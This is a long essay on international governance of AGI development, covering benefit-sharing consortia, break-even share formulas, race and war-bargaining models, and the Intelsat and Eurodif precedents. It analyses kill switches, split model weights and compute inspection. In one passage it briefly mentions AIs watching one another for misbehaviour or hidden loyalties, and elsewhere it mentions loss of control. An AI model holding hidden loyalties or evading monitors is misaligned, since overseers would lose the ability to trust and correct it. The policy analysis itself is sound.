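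The agreement could also collapse halfway. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the race would then be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused, because chip production keeps growing under Plan A and the racers would start with far more computing power. Someone who puts the risk of extinction without a deal at 99% has little to lose from such a collapse, but someone who puts it at 10%, and expects a shortage of chips to slow AI down, has a lot to lose.

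The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Algorism, each side's newest computers would be on territory the other could reach, so a government that broke the deal would lose the machines it needed to profit from breaking it. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It improves on the original in that the two sides would agree on the targets in advance.

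Scher and colleagues propose a stricter agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They admit that it would give up America's lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Companies would accept Plan A more readily because they could keep earning money from better models.

### A one-month convention

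MacAskill has also proposed a much shorter pause, in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), which Forethought published alongside his Intelsat plan. The United States would promise to stop frontier development for one month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion had begun. He uses the term for a period in which AI makes technology advance many times faster than before. He again calls the proposal work in progress that he doesn't plan to pursue.

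Other countries could send delegates to a convention during that month if they verifiably paused and didn't steal model weights or commit other aggression. The delegates would draft treaties on limits to AI, new weapons, resources in space, and how people keep economic power once machines can do their jobs. The United States would probably still make the final decisions. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the United Nations, when countries earned membership partly by joining the fight against the Axis powers but Americans wrote almost all of the charter.

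Countries would pause development for a month in exchange for a voice in the negotiations. A lagging country would give up little, but the deal wouldn't help it catch up or guarantee it money or access. Benefit sharing and joint development would be left to the negotiations. MacAskill mentions joint development as one way to enforce what the delegates agree, since they could require all further development to go through an international collaboration.

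He thinks the United States would gain because other countries would have less reason to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. The timing is also meant to help, because by then leaders would find the danger easier to believe and AI could help with the drafting, but no country would yet be powerful enough to ignore the rest.

The plan therefore needs an American lead of more than a month and an intelligence explosion that lasts for months or a few years. MacAskill expects both. A commenter points out that the panel might also announce an explosion that wasn't happening, and that governments might neglect slower dangers while they waited for one. A month is also very short, given how little Washington and Beijing settled in all of autumn 2026. MacAskill expects most of the drafting to happen beforehand, but governments would be most likely to leave the hardest questions until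 last.

### What a monopoly costs and how much time it buys

Bostrom fears that a monopoly under one government would exclude nearly everyone else and could lead to an extreme concentration of power, whereas a company and a government can restrain each other. If AGI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a monopoly would also mean slower progress and higher prices. Abecassis and colleagues worry that a monopoly supplier could cut its customers off. They add that the members of a joint monopoly would find it harder to agree on withholding a technology because their interests differ, which is a point in favour of a joint monopoly over an American one.

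Under Plan A, AIs from different companies and countries watch one another for signs of misbehaviour. A single project would have to provide its own watchers, which might share any error or hidden loyalty in the AIs they watch. Under MacAskill's convention, the leader could become so powerful that it no longer has to keep its agreements. He answers that the United States might choose to keep them, but this is a weak safeguard.

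The best defence of a monopoly is that it allows time to pause for safety, as MacAskill argues for his coalition. Bostrom describes the same argument but points out that a government could create the necessary lead by licensing only one company, whose shares foreigners could still buy. The argument therefore doesn't by itself favour a consortium.

A monopoly can pause only for as long as its lead over whoever remains outside. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with its own satellite system. A Western project that left China out might likewise gain only a few months, if that was the size of its lead. Plan A would give both powers about a decade, because neither would need a lead to pause. But it requires each of them to open nearly all its AI data centres to the other's inspectors. If they won't agree to that, a monopoly's few months may be the only pause available.

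## Is a share worth more than a national project?

A monopoly on AGI lasts only as long as the states that could break it choose not to build their own, and a state will hold back only if its share is worth more than a national project. The sketch in the first section showed that a state likely to win the race needs a larger share than one unlikely to win. A slightly fuller version adds the risk of accidents and the harm of living under someone else's AGI, and gives the smallest share that would persuade a state to hold back.

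### The break-even share

The letter *q*, which earlier stood for the chance of winning, now stands for the chance that the project pays what it promised. All the values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | The state's chance of winning if it races | 10% |
| *G* | What it gains by winning | 100 |
| *d* | What it loses by living under another's AGI | 50 |
| *c* | What racing costs | 2 |
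| *r* | What it expects to lose through accidents or sabotage if it races | 3 |
| *q* | The chance that the project pays the share | 50% |
| *B* | The joint project's total benefits | 100 |
| *s* | The state's share of those benefits | to be found |

A state that races gains *G* if it wins and loses *d* if it doesn't, and bears the costs either way. Racing is therefore worth

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* − *r*.

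If it abstains, somebody else builds AGI, so it loses *d* for certain and expects its share in return:

*qsB* − *d*.

The two are equal when the share is

s* = (pG + pd − c − r) / (qB).

The term *pd* appears because an abstaining state gives up its chance of escaping the loss *d*. With the values in the table, that chance and the chance of winning the prize are together worth 0.1 × 150 = 15. Racing costs 5, so the share has to be worth 10 in expectation. Since the state thinks the promise has only a 50% chance of being kept, it needs to be promised 20% of all the benefits.

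| Chance of winning | Share needed if *q* = 50% | Share needed if *q* = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | none | none |
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 110% | 55% |

If a state's chance of winning the race doubles from 5% to 10%, the share of the benefits it would demand for giving up its own project quadruples. This is because the costs of racing offset most of the expected gain from a small chance of winning, but a much smaller fraction of the gain from a larger one. A state that has a 40% chance of winning and doubts the consortium will keep its promise would refuse to join even if offered all the benefits.

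MacAskill's draft treaty reserves about 1% of the equity for China. Under these assumptions, a state with less than a 3.3% chance of winning would abstain even without equity, so a 1% share would change the decision only for states with chances between 3.3% and about 3.7%. If a state trusted the promise completely, the upper limit would rise to 4%. A Chinese government that thinks it can catch up with the United States surely rates its chances higher than that.

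China would also gain from using the project's models, which could be worth much more than the equity. Suppose that half the benefits go to customers, in proportion to the size of their economies, and the other half to shareholders. China produces about a sixth of the world's output, so its total share would be nearly 9%. That is enough for a state with a 6% chance of winning, if the project sells cheaply. China could get to 20% by buying equity as a member, but then it would be paying for its share.

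### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, an abstaining state suffers the full loss *d* whatever the terms of the deal, but a veto, or a security promise it believed, would reduce that loss by making the other side's AGI less threatening. In the 10% example, reducing the loss by a fifth, from 50 to 40, makes the state willing to abstain without any share, so this fairly modest gain in safety is worth as much to it as 20% of the benefits.

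Control matters even more between two leading states. Suppose one has a 60% chance of winning and the other 40%, and both trust the promise completely. By the formula, they need shares of 85% and 55%, which add up to 140%, so no division of the profits can satisfy both. If they governed the project together, so that neither had to live under the other's AGI, the shares they needed would fall to 35% and 5%. Even if each thought the promise had only a 50% chance of being kept, the total would be 80%, so joint control might still settle the race.

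The formula also assumes that a state that races and loses is as badly off as one that never tried. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt this. A state whose AI is only one step ahead may not be able to dominate its rival. It may need a much larger lead, such as an AI at capability level 30 when the rival's is at level 15. Such a lead is hard to keep because rivals can train their own models on the answers of the leader's model or steal its weights. On a five-level scale of security, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, which is too low to stop a determined government from stealing weights.

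If coming a close second halves the loss from 50 to 25, racing partly insures a state against losing, and the state with a 10% chance wants 65% of the benefits before it will abstain. But if no state can dominate another, *d* is zero for everyone and 10% is enough. Doubt about decisive advantage can therefore greatly raise or lower the share a state requires to abstain, depending on how far behind it would fall if it did. Good access to the project's models would keep it from falling far behind.

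There are two further gaps. First, governments act on what they believe their chances are, and two confident rivals may each put their own at 60%. Second, *r* counts only the danger a state adds for itself by racing, which would include any threats of sabotage. An accident in someone else's laboratory could also harm a state that abstains, and a joint project with no close rival might be safer for everyone, which would make *B* larger than *G*.

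### Does abundance make agreement easy?

AGI might produce so much wealth that even a small share would make any country rich. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, imagined humanity with a thousand times its present resources in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk to the effective altruism movement. Fighting over resources would look foolish, he argued, because cooperation would be a safer way to become much better off. He developed the idea in a 2024 essay of the same name. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and describes futures in which almost everyone gains and almost nobody loses. Drexler thinks governments could see their interests differently if they believed such futures were possible.

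The argument rests on diminishing returns. Suppose a government values every doubling of its resources equally, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 500 to 1,000. It has 1 unit today, and the winner of the race will have 1,000, which is about ten doublings. An even chance of ten doublings is worth the same as five certain ones. Five doublings turn 1 unit into about 32, so the government would accept 3.2% of the total instead of an even chance of winning all of it. With a 10% chance of winning, it would accept 0.2%. If AI made only 10 units available, the government would need 32% to give up an even chance. As Drexler argues, the more there is to divide, the smaller the fraction that satisfies each party.

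Forethought similarly argues that allies might accept terms that favour the United States in an Intelsat for AGI, because even a small share of the enormous gains would be worth a great deal. This seems right for most countries. A government that wants better hospitals and higher incomes, and has no prospect of leading in AI, would be foolish to refuse such a share.

Trust still matters. If the government with an even chance of winning thinks the promise also has only an even chance of being kept, it is choosing between two equal gambles, so it again wants the full 1,000 units in exchange for its project.

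The argument fails when governments care about relative power. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year and China about $20 trillion. If an Intelsat for AGI earned $100 trillion a year and paid it out under MacAskill's formula, the United States would receive $52 trillion and China about $1 trillion. China would be richer, but its income would fall from two-thirds of America's to about a quarter. A larger profit would lower that ratio further. The United States could spend the difference on weapons, and China could not make up for that with its extra trillion.

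Rendall and colleagues accept that growth might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict, but they note that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. They also cite Jens Jørund Tyssedal's *The mirage of abundance*, which argues that AI cannot end scarcity. Even if AI could, only one state could be the strongest military power.

A RAND model shows that countries may not cooperate even when cooperation would bring the largest total gain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as each choosing a policy once, at the same time. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model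 includes accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

A consortium could therefore get most countries to give up their own projects for fairly little money, but it would have to offer a rival great power some limit on how far the others could pull ahead. Forethought recognizes part of this problem. It suggests sharing benefits with non-members so that members don't become overwhelmingly dominant, and mentions nuclear-armed non-members in particular. But a 1% share of the equity does very little to prevent that dominance.

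### What the race models find

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about how teams neglect safety. Several teams differ in skill and choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions builds AI first. The fewer precautions that team took, the more likely a disaster is. All the teams have the same level of "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing to one another. At enmity 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

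The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas, for a case in which the largest possible advantage in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

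Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects. A benefit share would reduce the danger by lowering enmity. If a losing team received half of what success is worth to the winner, its enmity would be 0.5, and the situation would move from the first row of the table to the second.

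Bostrom's open shareholding would give states that race little reason to stop, but in this model it would make them more careful. That is an argument for sharing even with them. The model can't show whether a share would persuade any state not to race, because every team in it races.

The effect of information is less favourable to a consortium. In the table, knowing more about skill always makes disaster more likely than knowing nothing, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Inspectors who verify that a state is not running its own project would also reveal how strong everyone is. If the deal then collapsed, the race that followed could be more reckless than one between states that didn't know each other's strength.

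Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, come closer to the choice between racing and abstaining. Their model has two identical countries, each of which develops AGI either at a normal pace or at a faster and riskier one. The first to succeed gets *F* and the other gets *L*. If either of them hurries, both suffer an expected harm *h*. A careful country facing a hurried one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. Hurrying is the better choice, whatever the other country does, if

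(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *L*) > *h*.

The left side is what a country gains by hurrying alone. Suppose *x* is 0.3, *F* is 100, *L* is 0 and *h* is 5. A country that hurries alone then gains 20 and loses 5. Both countries hurry, although both would be better off if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Extending the model to give the loser a share would raise *L*. If the winner's payoff stays at 100, the loser has to receive 75 to remove the temptation to hurry when *h* is 5, but only 25 when *h* is 15. If the loser is paid only when it kept to the normal pace, 30 is enough even with *h* at 5, because a country that hurries risks its share. The share can therefore be much smaller if countries have a well-informed fear of an accident, or if there is a strict rule for losing it.

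Two countries may still hurry even when neither would gain by hurrying against a careful rival. In the RAND model, two careful countries then have no reason to speed up, but two hurrying countries have no reason to slow down either, because a country that slows down alone still suffers the harm and is less likely to win. Each will hold back only if it believes the other is doing the same. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, and they warn that their model assumes identical countries that agree about the risks.

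They also let the countries choose again in each period until AGI arrives. Ordinary AI profits before AGI now matter, and they matter more the further off AGI seems. In the original example, a country that hurries alone makes a net gain of 15 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any one year, an extra 1.7 a year for keeping to the normal pace is enough to offset that gain. With a 50% chance, it takes 15 a year. A consortium should therefore start paying abstaining states early, while AGI still seems distant and modest payments can work. MAGIC's timetable does the opposite, leaving large profits until last.

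Some writers think the risks are already high enough to change states' incentives. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the beliefs that usually motivate a race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that, if these beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the United States, because it could provoke a great-power war, end in loss of control, or undermine liberal democracy at home. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

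In a trust dilemma, a state needs almost no share to abstain. The break-even formula gives the same result for a state that expects to lose a lot by racing. In the 10% example, raising *r* from 3 to 13 removes the need for any share. But the state has to believe that racing is dangerous even if it races alone. Fearing only a mutual race isn't enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, with a payoff table that lowers the value of a race between two states from 2 to 1 to reflect catastrophic risks. A state still does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0).

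### Intelsat: who stayed out, and why

These models use invented numbers, but Intelsat's members actually had to choose between a share and a system of their own. According to Forethought's history, the United States could have built a satellite network alone, since it had launched the first communications satellite in 1958 and was well ahead of everyone else. But after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President Kennedy wanted a quick success in space, and a worldwide network open to poor countries promised one. The US government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which planned a system that would mainly have served rich countries.

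In 1962, Congress created COMSAT, a private company, and told it to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers received half the shares and the public the other half. AT&T was probably the only organisation outside the government that could have built a rival system soon. It gave up its plan to do so under a scheme that offered carriers a stake, but Congress had left it little choice.

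The European governments considered threatening to build their own system, but their technology wasn't good enough, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. Under the interim agreements of August 1964, each member's vote depended on its expected use of the system, measured by telephone traffic. The United States got 60.1%, helped by a rule that counted long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. Its vote could not fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined later. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, which left Europe with roughly 30%.

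Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets and launches, so that Europe could delay those decisions but not block them. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to technical information. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to the money their countries had invested, if they matched competitors on price and quality.

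In exchange, members accepted a single global system, and the interim agreements did not allow regional ones. The United States could enforce this more strongly through its control of launches than through the agreement itself. A 1965 presidential directive barred American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and President Johnson's government reissued it in 1967. No other Western country had a rocket that could launch these satellites. In the formula, Europe's chance of succeeding alone was close to zero and the cost of trying was very high, so the break-even share was zero. Europe's 30% made the arrangement more pleasant but probably wasn't what kept Europe from competing.

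The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat. It proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1968 and set it up in 1971, but Intersputnik remained tiny by comparison. The Soviet Union had no share in Intelsat that could explain its restraint. Its satellite technology was behind, and it had little need for an international network because most of its long-distance communication was domestic. AGI differs in an important way, because every great power could use it at home.

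European governments had accepted the American terms partly because the agreement promised a renegotiation, and they correctly expected to be stronger by then. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% however much the United States used the system, and ended COMSAT's management by 1979. The agreements still referred to a single system but added a procedure for setting up separate ones.

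Intelsat's members soon built satellite systems of their own. France and Germany launched Symphonie, a regional satellite, in 1974, though still on an American rocket. The European Space Agency had its own launcher, Ariane, by 1979, and the first satellite of Eutelsat, a European regional organisation, followed in 1983. Canada had launched a domestic satellite before Intelsat's 1973 agreements took effect. These countries kept their shares in Intelsat while competing with it, as shareholders in Bostrom's AGI Corp could.

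In 1984 President Reagan let American companies compete with Intelsat. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened four years later and took much of Intelsat's telephone business. Competition pushed down prices in rich countries, and because Intelsat's rules required it to charge all customers the same prices, poor countries paid less too. After the Cold War, the United States also cared less about using satellites to win over poor countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

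None of these governments clearly chose a share over a system it could have built because the share was worth more. Western Europe held back only until it could compete, and the Soviet Union had little to gain from competing. Intelsat better supports the claim that a leader may prefer a majority stake in a shared system to sole ownership. The United States gave up part of the profits in return for speed, goodwill and the cooperation of countries that had to provide ground stations.

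Intelsat also kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. If AGI is only a few years away, an AGI consortium might not need to last any longer. But China already has frontier developers and makes its own AI chips, so its position is closer to Europe's in 1974 than in 1964.

Even Intelsat's members shared only the commercial part of the technology, so they could split the profits from telephone calls without giving up their military communications. Their armed forces built separate, classified satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. That division would be much harder to keep with AGI, because the same model could improve a company's accounts and plan a cyberattack. A state that promised not to train such a model would be giving up both the commercial and the military uses.

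## Would either side keep the bargain?

A state that gives up developing AGI in return for a share of the benefits has to trust the project to keep sharing them for as long as AGI matters, which may be permanently. Once the project has AGI, it might stop sharing them because nobody could punish it. The project has to trust the state too, because a government could collect its share and train a model in secret without anyone noticing.

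### Why a change in power can undo a deal

War destroys things both sides value, so there is almost always a settlement both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why governments sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. The second is the commitment problem, in which governments may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to trust each other to uphold a deal.

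James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" uses two gunslingers to show why a bargain can fail even when both sides prefer it to fighting. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a duel. With no sheriff in town, neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone. People who expect to deal with each other again often keep promises for fear of retaliation, but a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Similarly, if AGI gives the consortium a decisive advantage, an abstaining state couldn't retaliate if the consortium broke its promises.

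Fearon's model of preventive war fits the consortium more closely. Two states divide something worth 1 each year, and whoever wins a war gets all of it from then on. State A is growing stronger. Its chance of winning a war is *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ in every later year. A unit received next year is worth *δ* today, and war would cost state B an amount *C*. B does better to attack now if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *C*(1 − *δ*)².

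If *δ* is 0.9 and war costs B half a year's worth of the prize, a rise in A's chances of winning from 50% to 57% is enough to make B prefer war now. B fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, rather than a later attack, and A could demand those terms without any ill will.

AGI might raise A's chances from 50% to nearly 100%. The formula doesn't cover this case, because A can't take more than the whole prize. B expects nothing from next year on, so the best A can offer is the whole prize this year, worth 1. Fighting now gives B an even chance of a prize worth 10 in total, or an expected 5 before costs. B therefore fights unless war would cost it more than 4. Both sides would do better to split the prize evenly every year than to fight, but A can't bind itself to keep handing over B's half.

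The losses from nuclear war would presumably be far greater than 4, which should discourage an open attack, but racing, theft and sabotage carry smaller losses. However, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state close to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid changes in the distribution of power cause all the kinds of commitment problem Fearon describes. If AGI's effects took decades to spread, the parties could adjust the agreement every few years, and neither would ever be powerful enough to dictate terms to the other.

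Forethought's draft treaty postpones its definitive terms, possibly until after AGI, which puts abstaining states at a disadvantage. Intelsat's European members gained from a similar delay because they were catching up, but these states would be negotiating after the project had moved further ahead of them. Some of the promises are also too vague to enforce. The treaty promises abstaining states a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, for example, but doesn't require anyone to define "fair" until the definitive terms are negotiated.

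### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill's technical safeguards address one particular betrayal, in which the United States takes over the project's data centres once it has AGI. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

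Forethought's newsletter version suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, for this. To let any two of three people recover a key, the method sets the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and gives each person one point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. Any two people can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. To require six founders out of nine, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

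The United States would hold one of the nine parts of the decryption key, however much equity it had, and any four founders could block decryption. In principle, this protects the smaller founders better than the voting rules do. But a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the project's compute would be on American territory. If the United States seized a data centre while the model was running, it might be able to copy the weights to other machines, which a kill switch in the data centre would not stop.

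MacAskill thinks the United States might find a milder version of the switches easier to accept. Each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy its own chips if it thought others were breaking the agreement. If ownership followed location, the eight smaller founders could destroy half the chips, and the United States would keep the other half. The draft treaty requires only the split in location and does not mention kill switches or divided weights.

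Even if these safeguards worked perfectly, they would give an abstaining state no leverage over the project. The state would have no switch and no part of the key, and the founders who held them would all gain by not paying it. If the project earned $1 trillion a year and the investors divided the abstaining states' 10% among themselves in proportion to their shares, the United States would receive about $58 billion more a year.

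The founders could get out of the bargain without breaking the treaty, because a two-thirds vote can amend it or rule that a country is no longer in good standing, and they hold 67% of the votes. The draft could close this loophole by stating that the rights it gives outsiders are meant to be irrevocable. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties couldn't then withdraw those rights without the outsiders' consent.

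If the treaty required six of the nine founders to agree before cutting China off, the four that export heavily to China could block the vote. But whether they did would depend on their governments at the time, and most abstaining states matter much less to their economies than China does.

### Compute abroad, early payment and legal title

All of the project's compute would be in founding countries. Putting a data centre inside an abstaining state would give that state physical control of some of it. Fearon points out that a rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by transferring part of its new strength to the potential attacker, and that European powers did something similar when they gained territory and let their rivals take some as "compensation".

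Suppose the project put 50,000 H100-class chips in an abstaining state and then stopped paying. If the state seized the chips, it would need about 19 months for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, at the speed used earlier for EFAI. That might worry the project, though the state would probably be too slow to match it.

The project would want to make the chips useless to a government that seized them for a training run. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a report on how an American government project could reduce its risks, recommends exploring controls built into AI chips. Chips that only ran approved models would let a consortium share hardware without helping anyone train new ones. They would also be worth much less to a government that seized them, so each improvement in the project's security weakens the abstaining state's guarantee.

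Money paid in advance doesn't depend on how the project behaves after AGI. In the earlier break-even example, a state with a 10% chance of winning needed a promise of 20% of all benefits if it thought the promise had even odds of being kept. If it received 5% of the benefits in advance, it would need a promise of only another 10%.

Most of the benefits would come from AGI, but early payments have to come out of present budgets. If the project's total benefits were worth $100 trillion, the advance would be $5 trillion, five times what MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade. The state might also take the money and resume training. Paying in instalments after successful inspections would limit the risk to both sides.

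Legally protected shares, as in Bostrom's plan, are cheaper to offer because they need no money up front. However, a government can leave foreign shareholders their shares and still take control of what the company builds and who can use it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act authorises the American president to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Read literally, the act might let the president reserve the necessary computing resources for one national project, although lawyers dispute whether this would work.

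### Iran's stake in a French uranium plant

Eurodif, a company founded in 1973 by France, Belgium, Italy and Spain, enriched uranium in southern France. Enrichment makes natural uranium usable as reactor fuel and, if it continues far enough, in bombs. Iran joined later through an indirect stake. The partners helped finance the plant and could claim fuel in proportion to their shares, but France kept the enrichment process to itself.

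France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, described the terms in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). Under agreements signed in February 1975, Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Iran held 10% of Eurodif through a joint company, Sofidif, and had a right to 10% of its enriched uranium. Genton's report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1980), forecast that the finished plant would supply about a hundred reactors a year, so Iran's share would have fuelled about ten. France controlled 51.53% of the capital, almost exactly the share MacAskill would give the United States.

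Iran broke the bargain first. After the 1979 revolution, its new government abandoned the shah's nuclear programme, told Eurodif it would not honour its contracts, and stopped paying. Eurodif put its losses at more than 9 billion francs. In October 1979 it obtained a court order freezing the money France owed Iran for the loan. French judges argued for almost ten years over whether a foreign state's money was immune from such an order. In March 1989 the Court of Cassation upheld the freeze because the loan had financed a commercial activity.

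By then, Iran had already recovered some of the money through negotiation. The two governments announced a repayment agreement in October 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), and France paid $330 million the following month. MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989) reports that the total had reached $630 million by September 1989. Armed groups allied with Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon when the payments began, so the payments may be better evidence for the value of outside pressure than for that of a contract.

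Iran had meanwhile changed its mind about nuclear power. In July 1991 it demanded enriched uranium as part of a settlement. France refused and the talks stopped, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. They settled at the end of the year. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* puts Iran's total reimbursement at $1.6 billion including interest, which had less buying power than $1 billion did in 1975. French firms received compensation for their cancelled contracts. Iran kept its indirect shareholding in Eurodif but never received any fuel from it.

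Iran's shareholding turned out to be worth very little. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to uranium. France was also withholding Iran's dividends at the time because of United Nations sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme.

Because Iran defaulted, its case is an imperfect test of whether a project would pay an abstaining state that had kept its word. Still, Iran slowly got its money back but never got the fuel. An AGI project might likewise find it much easier to keep paying dividends than to keep giving a rival its best models. France also never had the overwhelming advantage over Iran that AGI might give a project over everyone outside it.

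The plant's location also mattered, because the partners other than France had to accept the political risk of depending on another country for a crucial part of their fuel supply. Genton writes that the Belgian and Italian sites were economically as good as the French one or better, but France insisted on its own. He lists avoiding that risk as one benefit of having the plant at home.

The episode also damaged a later bargain. In the mid-2000s Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and join a shared plant in Russia, a deal close to what an AGI consortium would offer. Arms Control Today suggests that Eurodif may help explain Iran's reluctance. Iran cited France's refusal to deliver as proof that it couldn't rely on foreign suppliers and needed to make its own fuel.

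### What inspectors can see

The project needs to know that an abstaining state isn't training models in secret. Inspectors can count chips, visit data centres and measure their electricity use. Scher and colleagues propose that states gather their AI chips in a small number of declared data centres, where monitors could see how the chips were used. Training runs would be monitored from 10²² FLOP, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned.

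A hundred-day training run at MacAskill's much higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 290,000 chips. They would draw around 400 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station.

A high limit on computing is far easier to verify than a low one, because small efforts are easier to hide. If investigators missed 1.5% of China's chips, as the AI Futures Project's estimate implies, about 3,500 H100 equivalents would stay hidden. They would draw roughly 5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres. At the usual speed, these chips would take 23 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, but only about eight days to perform 10²⁴.

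Better algorithms gradually remove that advantage. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then in a little under three years, a year-long run on the hidden chips could achieve what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. Inspectors would not see this happen, because a better algorithm may begin as a few lines of code and a small experiment. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes their agreement harder to verify, but this ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips.

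A state might also steal the project's weights, which would let it skip training. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so counting chips might not reveal the theft.

There is also little precedent for inspecting great powers, the states that matter most. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that International Atomic Energy Agency inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. Inspection can also harm a state that is keeping the agreement. Explosives are just as useful after an inspector counts them, but cyber weapons depend on secrecy, so listing them compromises them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that an American project fund a dedicated effort to develop verification technology and work with other countries on shared standards. This work would have to start well before anyone needed the results.

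How good does inspection have to be? The values from the break-even example give a rough answer. Suppose a secret project costs the state 2 and has a chance *w* of winning. Winning is worth 150 more than losing, because the state gets the prize of 100 and avoids a loss of 50. If it doesn't win, it still gets its share, worth *V*, unless inspectors catch it, which they do with probability *t*. Cheating doesn't pay if

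*t*(1 − *w*)*V* > *w*(150 − *V*) − 2.

The table shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating, first for a state that expects a share worth 10 and then for a state that thinks it has only a 50% chance of getting that share.

| Chance that a secret project wins | Detection needed if *V* = 10 | Detection needed if *V* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 18% |
| 3% | 23% | 48% |
| 5% | 53% | impossible |

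Fairly weak inspections are enough to deter a state if its secret project is hopeless and it trusts the consortium to pay its share. If the state doubts that it will be paid, it has less to lose by cheating, and inspectors have to be about twice as likely to catch it. In the last row of the table, even certain detection isn't enough to deter the state. A consortium that wants states to give up their projects would therefore do well to make its promises more believable as well as improve its inspections.

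Doubtful evidence can also give the project an excuse to stop paying. A government could announce that it suspected a secret laboratory, and the abstaining state couldn't prove that none existed. Under MacAskill's draft, the countries judging the case would save money by finding the abstaining state guilty. It would be much fairer if an independent panel had to see the evidence and payments continued until it ruled. The founders might reasonably object that they could be paying for a rival's secret project in the meantime.

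### Who goes first: the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a similar exchange. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal of that year as the historical precedent for an international monopoly. Under the proposal, an international authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. It would have distributed the plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be alerted and would still have plants of their own.

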